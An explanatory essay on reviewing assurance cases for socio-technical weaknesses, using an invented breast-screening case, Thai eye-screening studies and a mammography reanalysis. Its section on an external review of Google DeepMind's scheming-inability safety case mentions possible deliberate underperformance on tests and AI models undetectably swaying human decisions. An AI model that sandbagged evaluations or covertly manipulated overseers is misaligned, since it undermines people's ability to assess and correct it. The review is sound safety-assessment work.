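# Reviewing assurance cases for socio-technical weaknesses: scope, users, automation bias, independence, responsibilities and change over time

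## What an assurance case is and how people can weaken it

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 has a much-cited definition, quoted by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which requires the argument to show that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The stated use is therefore as much a part of the case as the system. American aviation authorities work on the same principle. They certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and consider software only in its role in a specific aircraft, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*.

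British industries took up safety cases after accidents. The nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire, and offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters in the late 1980s. Construction adopted them for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. With safety cases, a regulator sets goals, and the company that builds or runs the system chooses how to meet them and argues that it has done so. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. They also warn that a safety case can turn into mere paperwork, a danger that came to light in the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan.

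Even when its technical evidence is sound, an assurance case can fail because of what it assumes or omits about people, their work or their organisations. This kind of flaw is a socio-technical weakness. In aviation, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software meets its specification. They trace the failures to the safety requirements, and sometimes further back, to a poor description of the aircraft's surroundings or to trouble in the organisation. Their example is the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. This record does not show how common socio-technical weaknesses are, because a missing requirement need not concern people.

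### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system and its surroundings that can be true or false. Evidence is the facts the argument relies on, such as test results, reviews or records of past use. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is usually shaped like a tree. Smaller claims, or subclaims, support the top claim. Each branch ends in evidence, an assumption (a claim made without support) or a residual doubt (a doubt that remains after review and that a named person has assessed and accepted).

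In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, a summary of their method for building and examining cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the step from evidence to claim in two. The first part is a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, for example that radiologists missed 20% of the cancers in a set of test images. This then supports a useful claim about what the evidence means, for example that radiologists at this hospital will miss 20% of the cancers they see. The step deserves a careful reading because assumptions about people easily slip in between the two claims.

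Evidence also does little to support a claim if we would expect to see it whether or not the claim were true. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) therefore compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false. One measure, developed by I. J. Good, is log [P(*e* | *c*) / P(*e* | not *c*)]. Suppose that radiologists missed few cancers in a trial in which they knew that researchers were counting. They might have done nearly as well in the trial even if they miss many cancers in ordinary work. The ratio is then close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0, so the trial is weak evidence about ordinary work. The paper mostly advises against putting numbers on these judgements, since "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to expose a gap.

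Higher up the tree, subclaims combine to support a larger claim. This step is deductive if the subclaims guarantee the larger claim and inductive if they only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to make each step deductive where they can, which often requires a side claim, a condition that must hold for the subclaims to be sufficient. In their example, three subclaims support the claim that a test process is sound: the means of judging the results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the actual software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could have spoiled the tests, so the authors must add that as a side claim and find evidence for it.

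Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, had earlier taken a looser view, treating a case as an inductive argument that cannot amount to proof. The two positions are closer than they look, because a deductive argument about a real system still starts from premises that are only plausible. The stricter form helps reviewers because authors who use it have to write down conditions about people that they might otherwise leave out.

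A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an assurance case, whether a claim, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not justify the claim. For example, engineers may have checked a testing tool only against an earlier version of the system. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Reviewers record and grade the defeaters they find before anyone decides whether to deploy the system.

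Engineers widely use two notations to draw assurance cases. The consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls a claim a "goal" and a step of argument a "strategy". Rushby found that the diagrams differ mainly in the shapes of their boxes and the direction of their arrows, while the methods differ more in emphasis. CAE users write longer justifications for individual steps and have a small set of standard building blocks for those steps. GSN users put more weight on the structure of the whole argument and can start from ready-made patterns with critical questions.

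GSN also has separate boxes for context, assumptions and justifications, though Rushby complained in 2015 that their exact meaning was unsettled. For example, if a context box contains only the words "trained radiologist", one reader may take them as background and another as a condition that the hospital must enforce. Neither notation is compulsory, and *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, does not prescribe a format.

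### Who writes, reviews and relies on a case

The developer or operator of a system normally writes the case, or pays someone to write it. Certification bodies, auditors and regulators assess it. Those who rely on it include companies that build the system into a larger product, customers who buy it, and officials who approve it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says a case should also inform affected members of the public. A case can support decisions throughout a system's life, from accepting the first concept to deploying, changing and retiring the system, so its authors have to keep it up to date.

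This division of labour gives the authors an interest in the answer. They are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with after-the-fact assurance and cases that are paperwork exercises. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they typically take part only occasionally, and mostly towards the end.

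Those who rely on a case also need to understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its creators understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated documents now weaken that inference. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) describes how reviewers may think they understand a subject because the text is fluent or familiar, and discover how little they understand only when somebody asks them to explain it.

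### People in the system and people behind the argument

Some of the people who matter to an assurance case are part of the system it covers. They are the users who work with the machine, the operators who keep it running, the managers who set rules and staffing, and the bystanders who can be harmed without ever touching it. Managers are easy to overlook. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, and that their training, doctrine and procedures can build in excessive trust in automation.

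Authors and reviewers are not part of the system, but the argument depends on their work. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) contains sample claims about such people, for example that practitioners are competent to carry out the methods they use, and that someone has the responsibility and authority to manage the interactions between safety and security. A radiologist's error can harm a patient directly, whereas an author's error misleads the hospital about the risk. The authors have to correct that error in the argument, because changing the radiologist's working conditions will not fix it.

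The weaknesses that a reviewer should check for come from several places in the literature. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of system boundaries that are too narrow, of guidance that fits only trained operators, and of people who adapt to a system or use it in ways its designers never intended. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, groups automation bias, adaptation and differences among users as familiar disappointments of automation. Several of these problems also turned up when Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a published case for an AI model. With misaligned responsibilities and biased authorship added, the list runs to seven:

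- Narrow scope: the authors argue about the equipment or the algorithm and leave out people and procedures on which its safe use depends.
- Undifferentiated users: the authors describe a single typical user, although the real users differ in skill, workload or purpose.
- Automation bias: people rely too much on an automated aid, and so miss errors or accept wrong advice that they would have caught unaided.
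- Non-independent arguments: the authors count two safeguards or two lines of argument as separate, although the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely.
- Misaligned responsibilities: the authors make a person answerable for preventing a failure that the person lacks the time, information or authority to prevent.
- Adaptation: people and organisations change their behaviour as they get used to a system, so that early evidence no longer describes how they use it.
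- Bias in writing and review: authors look for support for the conclusion they want, and reviewers fail to search hard enough for reasons to reject it.

### An invented example: software for breast screening

A hospital plans to use software that marks suspected cancers on breast-screening images for a radiologist to judge. The hospital, the software and all the figures are invented.

The hospital screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer. The software fails to mark 10% of the cancers. A radiologist working unaided misses 20% of cancers, or 16 of the 80. When radiologists work with the software, they dismiss 5% of the cancers it marks. The hospital will accept at most 6 missed cancers.

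The safety case applies one miss rate to cancers that the software marks and another to cancers that it does not.

| | Cancers | Share that radiologists miss | Missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software leaves the cancer unmarked | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Software marks the cancer | 72 | 5% | 3.6 |
| Total | 80 | 6.5% | 5.2 |

The share of cancers missed is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.065, and 6.5% of 80 is 5.2. That is below the limit of 6, so the case passes. It is also well below the 16 cancers that unaided radiologists would miss. The figure of 5.2 is not a whole number because it is an average over many groups of 10,000 women. The hospital's limit applies to the same average, and the count in any single group could be higher or lower by chance.

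The example leaves out false alarms, the marks the software puts on images of the 9,920 women who do not have cancer. A real assurance case would have to address them, since they can lead to needless further tests.

Written out as a list, the argument looks like this. The word "people" marks each step that rests on an assumption about people.

- Top claim: radiologists working with the software miss on average no more than 6 cancers in every 10,000 women screened.
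  - Claim 1: the software fails to mark 10% of cancers.
    - Evidence: a test on stored images from women whose diagnosis is known.
  - Claim 2 (people): radiologists miss 20% of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked.
    - Evidence: records of the cancers that radiologists missed when they worked unaided.
  - Claim 3 (people): radiologists dismiss 5% of the cancers that the software marks correctly.
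    - Evidence: a trial in which radiologists read images with the software.
  - Side claim 4 (people): a radiologist examines every image in full, marked or not, and can act on any suspicion.
    - Assumption, with no evidence.
  - Side claim 5 (people): the women, the staff and the working conditions at the hospital resemble those in the tests, and will go on doing so.
    - Assumption, with no evidence.

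Only claim 1 is about the software alone, and its figure holds at the hospital only if staff take images like those in the test. The evidence for claim 2 comes from radiologists working without software, but the sum should use their conditional miss rate, which is the share they miss of the cancers that the software has also missed. A reviewer can record this mismatch as an undercutting defeater. A later audit showing that radiologists were dismissing more than 5% of correctly marked cancers would be a rebutting defeater for claim 3. The case passes by 0.8 of a cancer, so a modest error in the radiologists' figures could take the total past 6 even if the software performed exactly as it did in its tests.

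## Checking what the case covers and what it leaves out

Before checking any figure in an assurance case, a reviewer should find out what the case covers. In the screening example, the sum that gives 5.2 missed cancers is correct, but it has no row for images that the software cannot read. A reviewer could check every trial behind the sum without noticing the gap, because none of those trials covers such images.

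A review can open with five steps, in which the reviewer finds out:

- which decision the case supports
- which property the authors claim, and which harms they count
- what the system consists of, including its tools and safeguards
- where people will use the system, and who those people are
- how long the authors expect the case to hold.

The steps and their order come from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in which Barrett and colleagues examined a published case with little help from the company that wrote it. Each step has a document to ask for, and the reviewer also learns something about the case if nobody can produce it.

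### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case dealt with the risk that the model could do severe harm by secretly working towards aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to do this, mainly citing the model's behaviour in a set of tests. In a review published in April 2026, Barrett and colleagues credit the company with being more open about its reasoning, and about possible objections to it, than most developers who have published a safety justification for such a model.

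Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, about four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by its top claim before the project started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

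The reviewers began with background reading on safety cases and the CAE notation. Each then read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view. Next, in a structured analysis, they examined the scope and purpose of the case, checked the form and logic of the argument, built a model of the system and worked out how it could cause harm. They then split up to weigh the evidence and test the assumptions behind it. Last, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the claim of a case is false or unsupported.

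The team's combined notes from the first solo reading already contained many of the problems that the structured analysis later documented. Reviewers with more experience of AI and of safety work spotted more of them. When less than four person-months are available, a few experienced people reading separately may still find much of what a longer review would find.

Because of the lack of contact, the team spent time reconstructing material that the company might have been able to hand over, such as a model of the system. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early because of the gaps in its scope, and asked for the missing documents before going further. This is the practical reason for checking scope first.

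The reviewers note that several of the gaps they found may be documents that the company has but has not published. They recommend that developers who must keep a document confidential at least disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. An outside reviewer should therefore record "not supplied" and "does not exist" as different findings.

### The decision, the property and the harm

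A reviewer can ask for the record of the decision the case supports, or for a draft if nobody has decided yet. Either should name the person who decides and list the options open to them. If neither exists, the case may be a research exercise or a defence of a choice the organisation had already made.

It was unclear whether Google DeepMind's case had informed a real decision to deploy the model. The company cited the case in its model card, a public summary of the model, where it reported that an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached an alert threshold for dangerous abilities. But the company described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory in a later edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The reviewers listed 14 purposes the case might have had, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

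They then judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If the company meant the case as research, many of the gaps they found are the ordinary limits of a research paper, and the fault would lie with anyone who relied on it to deploy a model.

To check the property, a reviewer needs a written definition with a threshold, and the hazard log, which records the ways the system could do harm, with their causes, consequences and severity. Nobody can tell how strong the evidence needs to be without a threshold, and if there is no hazard log, the case may cover only the harms its authors had tests for.

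Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its case. In a separate paper, it had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a threshold, so they set their own at losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

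The company's top claim was also broader than its argument. The claim was that the model could not cause severe harm, but most of the case was about severe harm through secret scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim was also meant to cover ordinary mistakes, or a person misusing a model that was itself scheming. A reviewer can often find this kind of mismatch in minutes by comparing the wording of the top claim with the body of the case.

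### The system, the workplace and the period

Reviewers should ask for a diagram of the system that shows every component a safe outcome depends on, including tools, monitors and the people who can step in. The diagram should also mark the boundary of the case. If the authors don't have one, they may have tested only the part that was easiest to test.

Google DeepMind published no system model, so Barrett and colleagues built one. Two of its eleven components are people, one who sets the task and one who reviews and approves the work. The others include the software that assembles the language model's instructions, its memory, its access permissions, the safety monitors, the logs and the arrangements for responding to incidents. The company's tests covered only one of the eleven components, the language model.

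The company made this choice because it was arguing that the model lacked certain abilities wherever it was used. The reviewers reply that the other components can make up for what the model lacks. For example, a model that could not work out facts about its surroundings during a test might receive them in its instructions once deployed. This is a good reason to test the whole system, but the reviewers did not run such tests, so they do not show that the results would have been different.

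For the workplace, a reviewer should ask for a description of who will use the system, for which tasks, under what workload and with whose supervision. If the authors cannot provide one, they have probably assumed that work will be like the tests. Google DeepMind wrote that its case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant the AI company alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Nor could they tell which teams would use the model or who would check its output. A model that helps to maintain the software on billions of phones can do much more damage than one that a few researchers use, so it might need far more evidence.

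A reviewer can check what period the case covers by asking for an expiry date, a list of the changes that would reopen the case, and the means of detecting them. If there is neither an expiry date nor a list, the case is probably being treated as a one-off approval. Google DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to any measurable condition. The reviewers of that case also worried that it depends on the model being poor at things like planning and understanding its own situation, which developers try to improve because these abilities make a model more useful.

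### The three counter-cases

In their counter-cases, the reviewers argued only that the company had not justified its conclusion, not that the model would cause severe harm.

One counter-case concerns the eleven tests of how well the model understood its own situation. Nine of them checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They add that the company did not rule out that the model did badly on purpose, and that failing to do something in a test is weak evidence that a model could not do it elsewhere.

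Another counter-case concerns human oversight. The company assumed that people would supervise the model at least as well as companies supervise their employees, and that such supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers object that the company did not say who would check the model's work, who could stop the model or how quickly. They also doubt that people could keep up with its output. In the company's own tests, AI models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time.

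The reviewers use past accidents to challenge the claim that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm, but one clear example is enough to refute the claim.

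The remaining counter-case concerns the organisation around the model. The reviewers argue that test results alone cannot justify deployment, however good they are, and they name four other things that the company would have to show:

- It controls changes, so that results for one version of the model also apply to the next.
- Its testing tools are sound, and the model cannot tamper with them.
- Someone has the authority to veto a release under commercial pressure.
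- The people who do the safety work are competent, and can report problems without fear of blame.

The company might be able to answer many of the reviewers' points about oversight and the organisation by producing documents, if it has them, but it would need new evidence to answer the counter-case about the tests.

### Mapping the work before drawing the boundary

Assurance case writers usually start from the technology and add the people they can think of. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) recommend a human-centred approach of studying the whole work system and treating the technology as one element of it. For an assurance case, this means mapping the work before deciding what the case should cover.

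The authors looked back at 22 projects on AI, robots and autonomous machines, in fields from healthcare to quarrying, all supported by a single research programme. Only one project, on the use of AI in ambulance response in Wales, had used a method for understanding the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed people at work, and sorted what they found with a model called SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety), which divides a work system into six elements. For the invented breast-screening hospital, a map on these lines might contain:

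- Persons: the women who come for screening, the radiographers who take the images, the radiologists who read them, and the clerks who send out letters.
- Tasks: positioning the woman, taking the image, reading it, comparing it with earlier images, and recalling the woman for further tests.
- Tools and technology: the imaging machine, the marking software, the radiologist's screen, and the appointments system.
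- Organisation: staffing levels, training, reading targets, and the rules for disagreeing with the software.
- Physical environment: the light and noise in the reading room, and the space in a mobile screening van.
- External environment: national screening rules, the company that supplies the software, and the supply of qualified radiologists.

The map should also show how the elements affect one another. For instance, a new reading target may shorten the time a radiologist spends on images without marks. Preston and colleagues also suggest drawing up a "people map", as the ambulance project did, of all the users and everyone else with a stake in the system, so that the developers can take their views into account.

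Reviewers should not take the words "human-centred" in a case as a sign that somebody has done this work. One of the 22 projects was about drivers taking back control of automated cars. Its team called their framework human-centred, but Preston and colleagues found that the team had studied the exchange between driver and machine without adopting the wider approach. Researchers on another project, about fruit-picking robots, had listed hazards and scored their severity, but it was unclear whether they had considered the full system.

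There is little evidence that mapping makes systems safer. Preston and colleagues judged after the projects were done where a map could have helped, but they didn't test whether one would have uncovered a hazard that the researchers had missed. People who watched a system in use provide better evidence of what a technology-first approach can leave out.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and lead to blindness, and Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and getting a reading could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed software that could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and in principle give a result in under ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's report *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.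 Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied eleven Thai clinics as they began to use it. They visited regularly over eight months, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them.

Google's developers protected the software's accuracy by designing it to reject poor images. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, sometimes of eyes they believed were healthy. The clinics also had to upload each image, which Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports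 took 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

None of this means the software read images badly. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger Thai trial, which included 7,651 patients and ran from December 2018 to March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and for safety the researchers also had specialists look at every image. A case about the software's accuracy could therefore have been sound while patients were making needless journeys. If developers calculate accuracy only over the images their software accepts, the figure leaves out patients whose images were rejected.

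Google changed the procedure to address this. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team arranged for eye specialists to review the rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of referring every such patient automatically. Beede says that this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, but she gives no figures and was describing her own employer's project. She also reports that nurses could identify a patient with the disease at once and refer that patient sooner.

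The quality of retinal photographs seems to depend heavily on who takes them. MDedge, a medical news service, reported on an American study in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialist clinics had a trained eye photographer. Patients and equipment may also have differed, so staffing may not explain the whole gap.

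Accuracy can also fall in ordinary use. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software*, a study of similar software in primary care, cites a different device that found 87.2% of cases in its original test but only 79.4% in primary care.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) rechecked Google's software after it had screened more than 600,000 patients there. The paper's reasons for checking again were changes in how staff take images, in the calibration of machines and in the patients themselves. It measured how well the software performed, whereas Beede and colleagues studied the work around it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports a closer parallel to the Thai findings. Chatbots could identify medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but they did worse than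 a Google search when volunteers asked the questions, because of how the volunteers phrased them. The volunteers were not patients in a clinic, so this is weaker evidence about working conditions than the Thai study.

### When an exclusion is acceptable

Authors may object that such a wide case would be unmanageable, because everything in a hospital is connected to something else and a reviewer who asks for all of it will never finish. Barrett and colleagues came close to this problem when, after asking whether "internal deployment" meant one company or the whole of Google, they asked what the authors had assumed about the rest of the world. A wide case may also have thinner evidence. Habli and colleagues, who want safety cases to cover whole systems, concede that narrowly focused studies can offer stronger and more detailed evidence.

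The objection is strongest against trying to prove something about every element of a work system. Listing the elements takes much less work, and authors can openly exclude most of them from the case. A reviewer can accept an exclusion if the authors have stated it, justified it and found someone to take responsibility for it.

An exclusion counts as stated only if the case describes it specifically enough to check, for example as "images that the software rejects" rather than "operational issues".

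To justify an exclusion, an assurance case has to show either that the excluded matter cannot affect whether the top claim is true, or that another case covers it. Being hard to measure is not a good enough reason to leave something out. If the top claim depends on the excluded matter, the case has to include it as a side claim with evidence, or narrow the top claim. For example, slow internet connections are a fair exclusion from a claim that software reads images accurately, but not from a claim that patients receive a result the same day. Google DeepMind's treatment of human oversight fails this test because its argument depends on oversight that it did not describe.

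An exclusion has an owner when a named person with authority over the excluded risk has agreed in writing to manage it. Without an owner, each team can assume another team is handling the risk. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sorts severe risks into misuse by people, the automation of AI research, and models with unintended aims. Barrett and colleagues point out that a combination, such as a person misusing a model that also has unintended aims, fits none of these categories.

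Dividing a large case into linked parts also keeps it manageable. Habli and colleagues propose separate arguments about the AI model, the wider system that contains it and the ethics of using it. Specialists can then write and review each part, and the links show which part is supposed to deal with a given risk.

### The five steps in the breast-screening example

The invented hospital's case is short enough to take through all five steps.

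| Step | What the hospital has written | What the reviewer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The hospital plans to use the software | The record of who decides, and whether staffing will change as a result |
| Property and harm | On average no more than 6 missed cancers in every 10,000 women | A definition of "missed", and a hazard log that includes false alarms and delays |
| System | The software and a radiologist | A diagram that also shows the imaging machine, the radiographer and the recall letters |
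| Workplace | An assumption that conditions resemble those in the tests | A map of the work, and the number of images that the software could not read |
| Period | An assumption that conditions will stay the same | An expiry date, and a list of changes that would reopen the case |

Images that the software cannot read could change the result. Suppose radiologists read these images unaided and miss 20% of the cancers on them. Let *r* be the share of the 80 cancers that are on these images. If the hospital's other figures hold, the expected number of missed cancers is 16*r* + 5.2(1 − *r*), which is 5.2 + 10.8*r*. This exceeds 6 when *r* is above 0.074, or about 6 of the 80 cancers. If the software rejected a fifth of the images, roughly as in the Thai clinics, the total would be about 7.4.

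Breast imaging may produce far fewer unusable images than eye photography in a busy clinic, so the reviewer needs the hospital's own figure. With 7.4 missed cancers, the hospital would exceed its own limit and readers of the case would not know. It would still miss far fewer cancers than the 16 its radiologists miss unaided.

The hospital could reasonably leave false alarms out of this case if it said so, covered them in a second case and had the head of the recall clinic accept responsibility for them. It cannot leave out unreadable images in the same way, because the top claim is about every 10,000 women screened, and some of those women will have such images. It can either add a row to the sum, with a measured share of unreadable images and a measured miss rate for them, or narrow the top claim to women whose images the software can read and name someone responsible for the others.

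## Checking whether the case tells its users apart

Once the scope is clear, a reviewer can look at how the case describes the people within it. The breast-screening case describes its users only as "radiologists" and gives them all the same miss rates. Other cases refer to "the user", "the trained operator" or "competent staff". Claims worded this way can be true on average but false for many of the people they cover.

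One example is the 1998 label of the ImageChecker M1000, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). According to the label, "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" compared with routine screening, provided readers use the program as instructed. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) quotes this claim because its own results appear to contradict it.

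Guidance on self-driving cars by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, contains another example. Tesla's Autopilot relies on a driver who stays alert while the car does most of the driving, and the guidance asks whether research shows that the average driver can do this. Even if the average driver can, some drivers may not. Users can differ in at least five ways that affect a case:

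- Skill: some people do the task much better than others before they have any help.
- Workload: Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describe a study in which time limits made clinicians worse at diagnosis. Those who had AI advice relied on it and did as well as colleagues without a time limit, so hurried users may depend more on the advice being right.
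- Culture: driving styles and attitudes vary between countries, and within them.
- Experience with the tool: radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they learn where the software tends to go wrong and recheck those findings more carefully. A newcomer cannot do this yet.
- Role: pedestrians and cyclists never operate a self-driving car but have to predict what it will do. In breast screening, the women themselves never touch the software.

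Reviewers can test a claim by making the user more specific. For example, they can change "a radiologist" to "a newly hired radiologist at the end of a long shift" and check whether any of the evidence still applies.

### What to ask for

Reviewers mainly need results by user group and task difficulty, along with the overall average. Difficulty matters because groups often do different work. If a hospital sends its hardest images to its best readers, their results may look no better than anyone else's.

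Pooling easy and hard cases can also hide an effect within a single group of users. *Performance of Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Ultrasonography for Detection of Breast Lesions* compared a novice with an experienced reader. With the software, the experienced reader did not improve significantly over all lesions, but both readers improved significantly on lesions of 2 cm or less.

For each group, the reviewer should ask how many people took part, how many cases they judged and how wide the margin of error is. The reviewer also needs to know the mix of users in the trial and in the workplace, because an average from one mix may not hold for another. For people who never operate the system, the reviewer needs a record of what happens to them instead. Bloomfield calls for a similar analysis of the automation of assurance work, showing who wins and who loses in each role.

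If the only evidence is an average across users, the reviewer can record an undercutting defeater against any claim about individual users or about a workplace with a different mix of users.

### A reanalysis of computer-aided mammography

Povyakalo and colleagues found signs that an average can hide opposite effects. They reanalysed a trial of the ImageChecker that Taylor and colleagues had published in 2004. The trial's 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians read 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. Screening had caught 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, although experts who later reviewed the images judged that readers should have caught them. Each reader examined every mammogram once with the program's marks and once without, in random order.

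Taylor and colleagues found that the program did not significantly change readers' sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom they recalled for more tests) or specificity (the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall). They also found no evidence that it affected able and less able readers differently.

For the reanalysis, Povyakalo and colleagues scored every cancer and every reader. The difficulty of a cancer, *d*, is the share of readers who missed it without the program. The ability of a reader, *s*, comes from the reader's unaided results:

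*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

The team then used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. One equation estimated the probability that a reader of ability *s* would recall a woman whose cancer had difficulty *d* when the reader worked with the program, and another estimated the same probability without it. The equations could contain *d* and *s*, their squares and cubes, and products of the two. A stepwise procedure added the most informative terms and dropped those that stopped being useful, with a penalty for each extra term to discourage the equations from fitting noise. The estimated impact of the program is the difference between the two probabilities:

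impact(*d*, *s*) = *p*<sub>with</sub>(*d*, *s*) − *p*<sub>without</sub>(*d*, *s*)

A plot of this impact had regions of gain and loss. The team divided the plot at *s* = 0.65 and *d* = 0.5, then examined the readers' actual decisions. With the program, the 44 less able readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% CI 0.3 to 2.8), but the six ablest readers caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (95% CI 3.4 to 25.7).

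Without the program, the six had caught 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers 29%, so the loss was larger than their original advantage. The program correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the original trial found no overall effect because gains and losses cancelled out.

The analysis was exploratory, and the result for the most able readers comes from six people and about 90 decisions. The team chose the dividing lines after seeing the plot, and describes the line between readers as "ad hoc". The confidence intervals do not account for that choice.

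The ability scores also came from the same unaided readings that the team compared with the aided ones. A reader who did well by chance in the unaided session would get a high score and then seem to get worse with the program. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much influence, because the link between readers' ability scores and their unaided sensitivity was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but with only 50 readers that result is weak evidence.

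In the team's other experiments, which used sets of images with many cancers that the program had failed to mark, radiologists caught significantly fewer cancers with the program than without it. The evidence that the program can make readers worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it mainly harms the best readers.

### Experts and novices in recent studies

Recent studies often find that less expert users gain more from AI advice, but they do not all agree, and few find that experts get worse.

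The largest study, *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025), compared 577,742 screening examinations from before and after five groups of clinics introduced AI. The 60 general radiologists went from finding 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations to 4.99. The 35 breast specialists went from 4.47 to 4.76, which was not a significant change, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*.

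McCabe works for the company that makes the software. The clinics also introduced a second check, in which breast specialists reviewed suspicious images that the first reader had passed as normal, so the software's marks may not explain the whole gain. The study had no data on missed cancers, the subject of the invented hospital's case.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, from Singapore, reports a similar pattern. With AI, sensitivity rose by 4.7 percentage points among junior trainees, 8.7 among senior trainees and 2 among consultants, though the interval for consultants ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.4. A 2026 review, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, also found the largest gains among less experienced readers.

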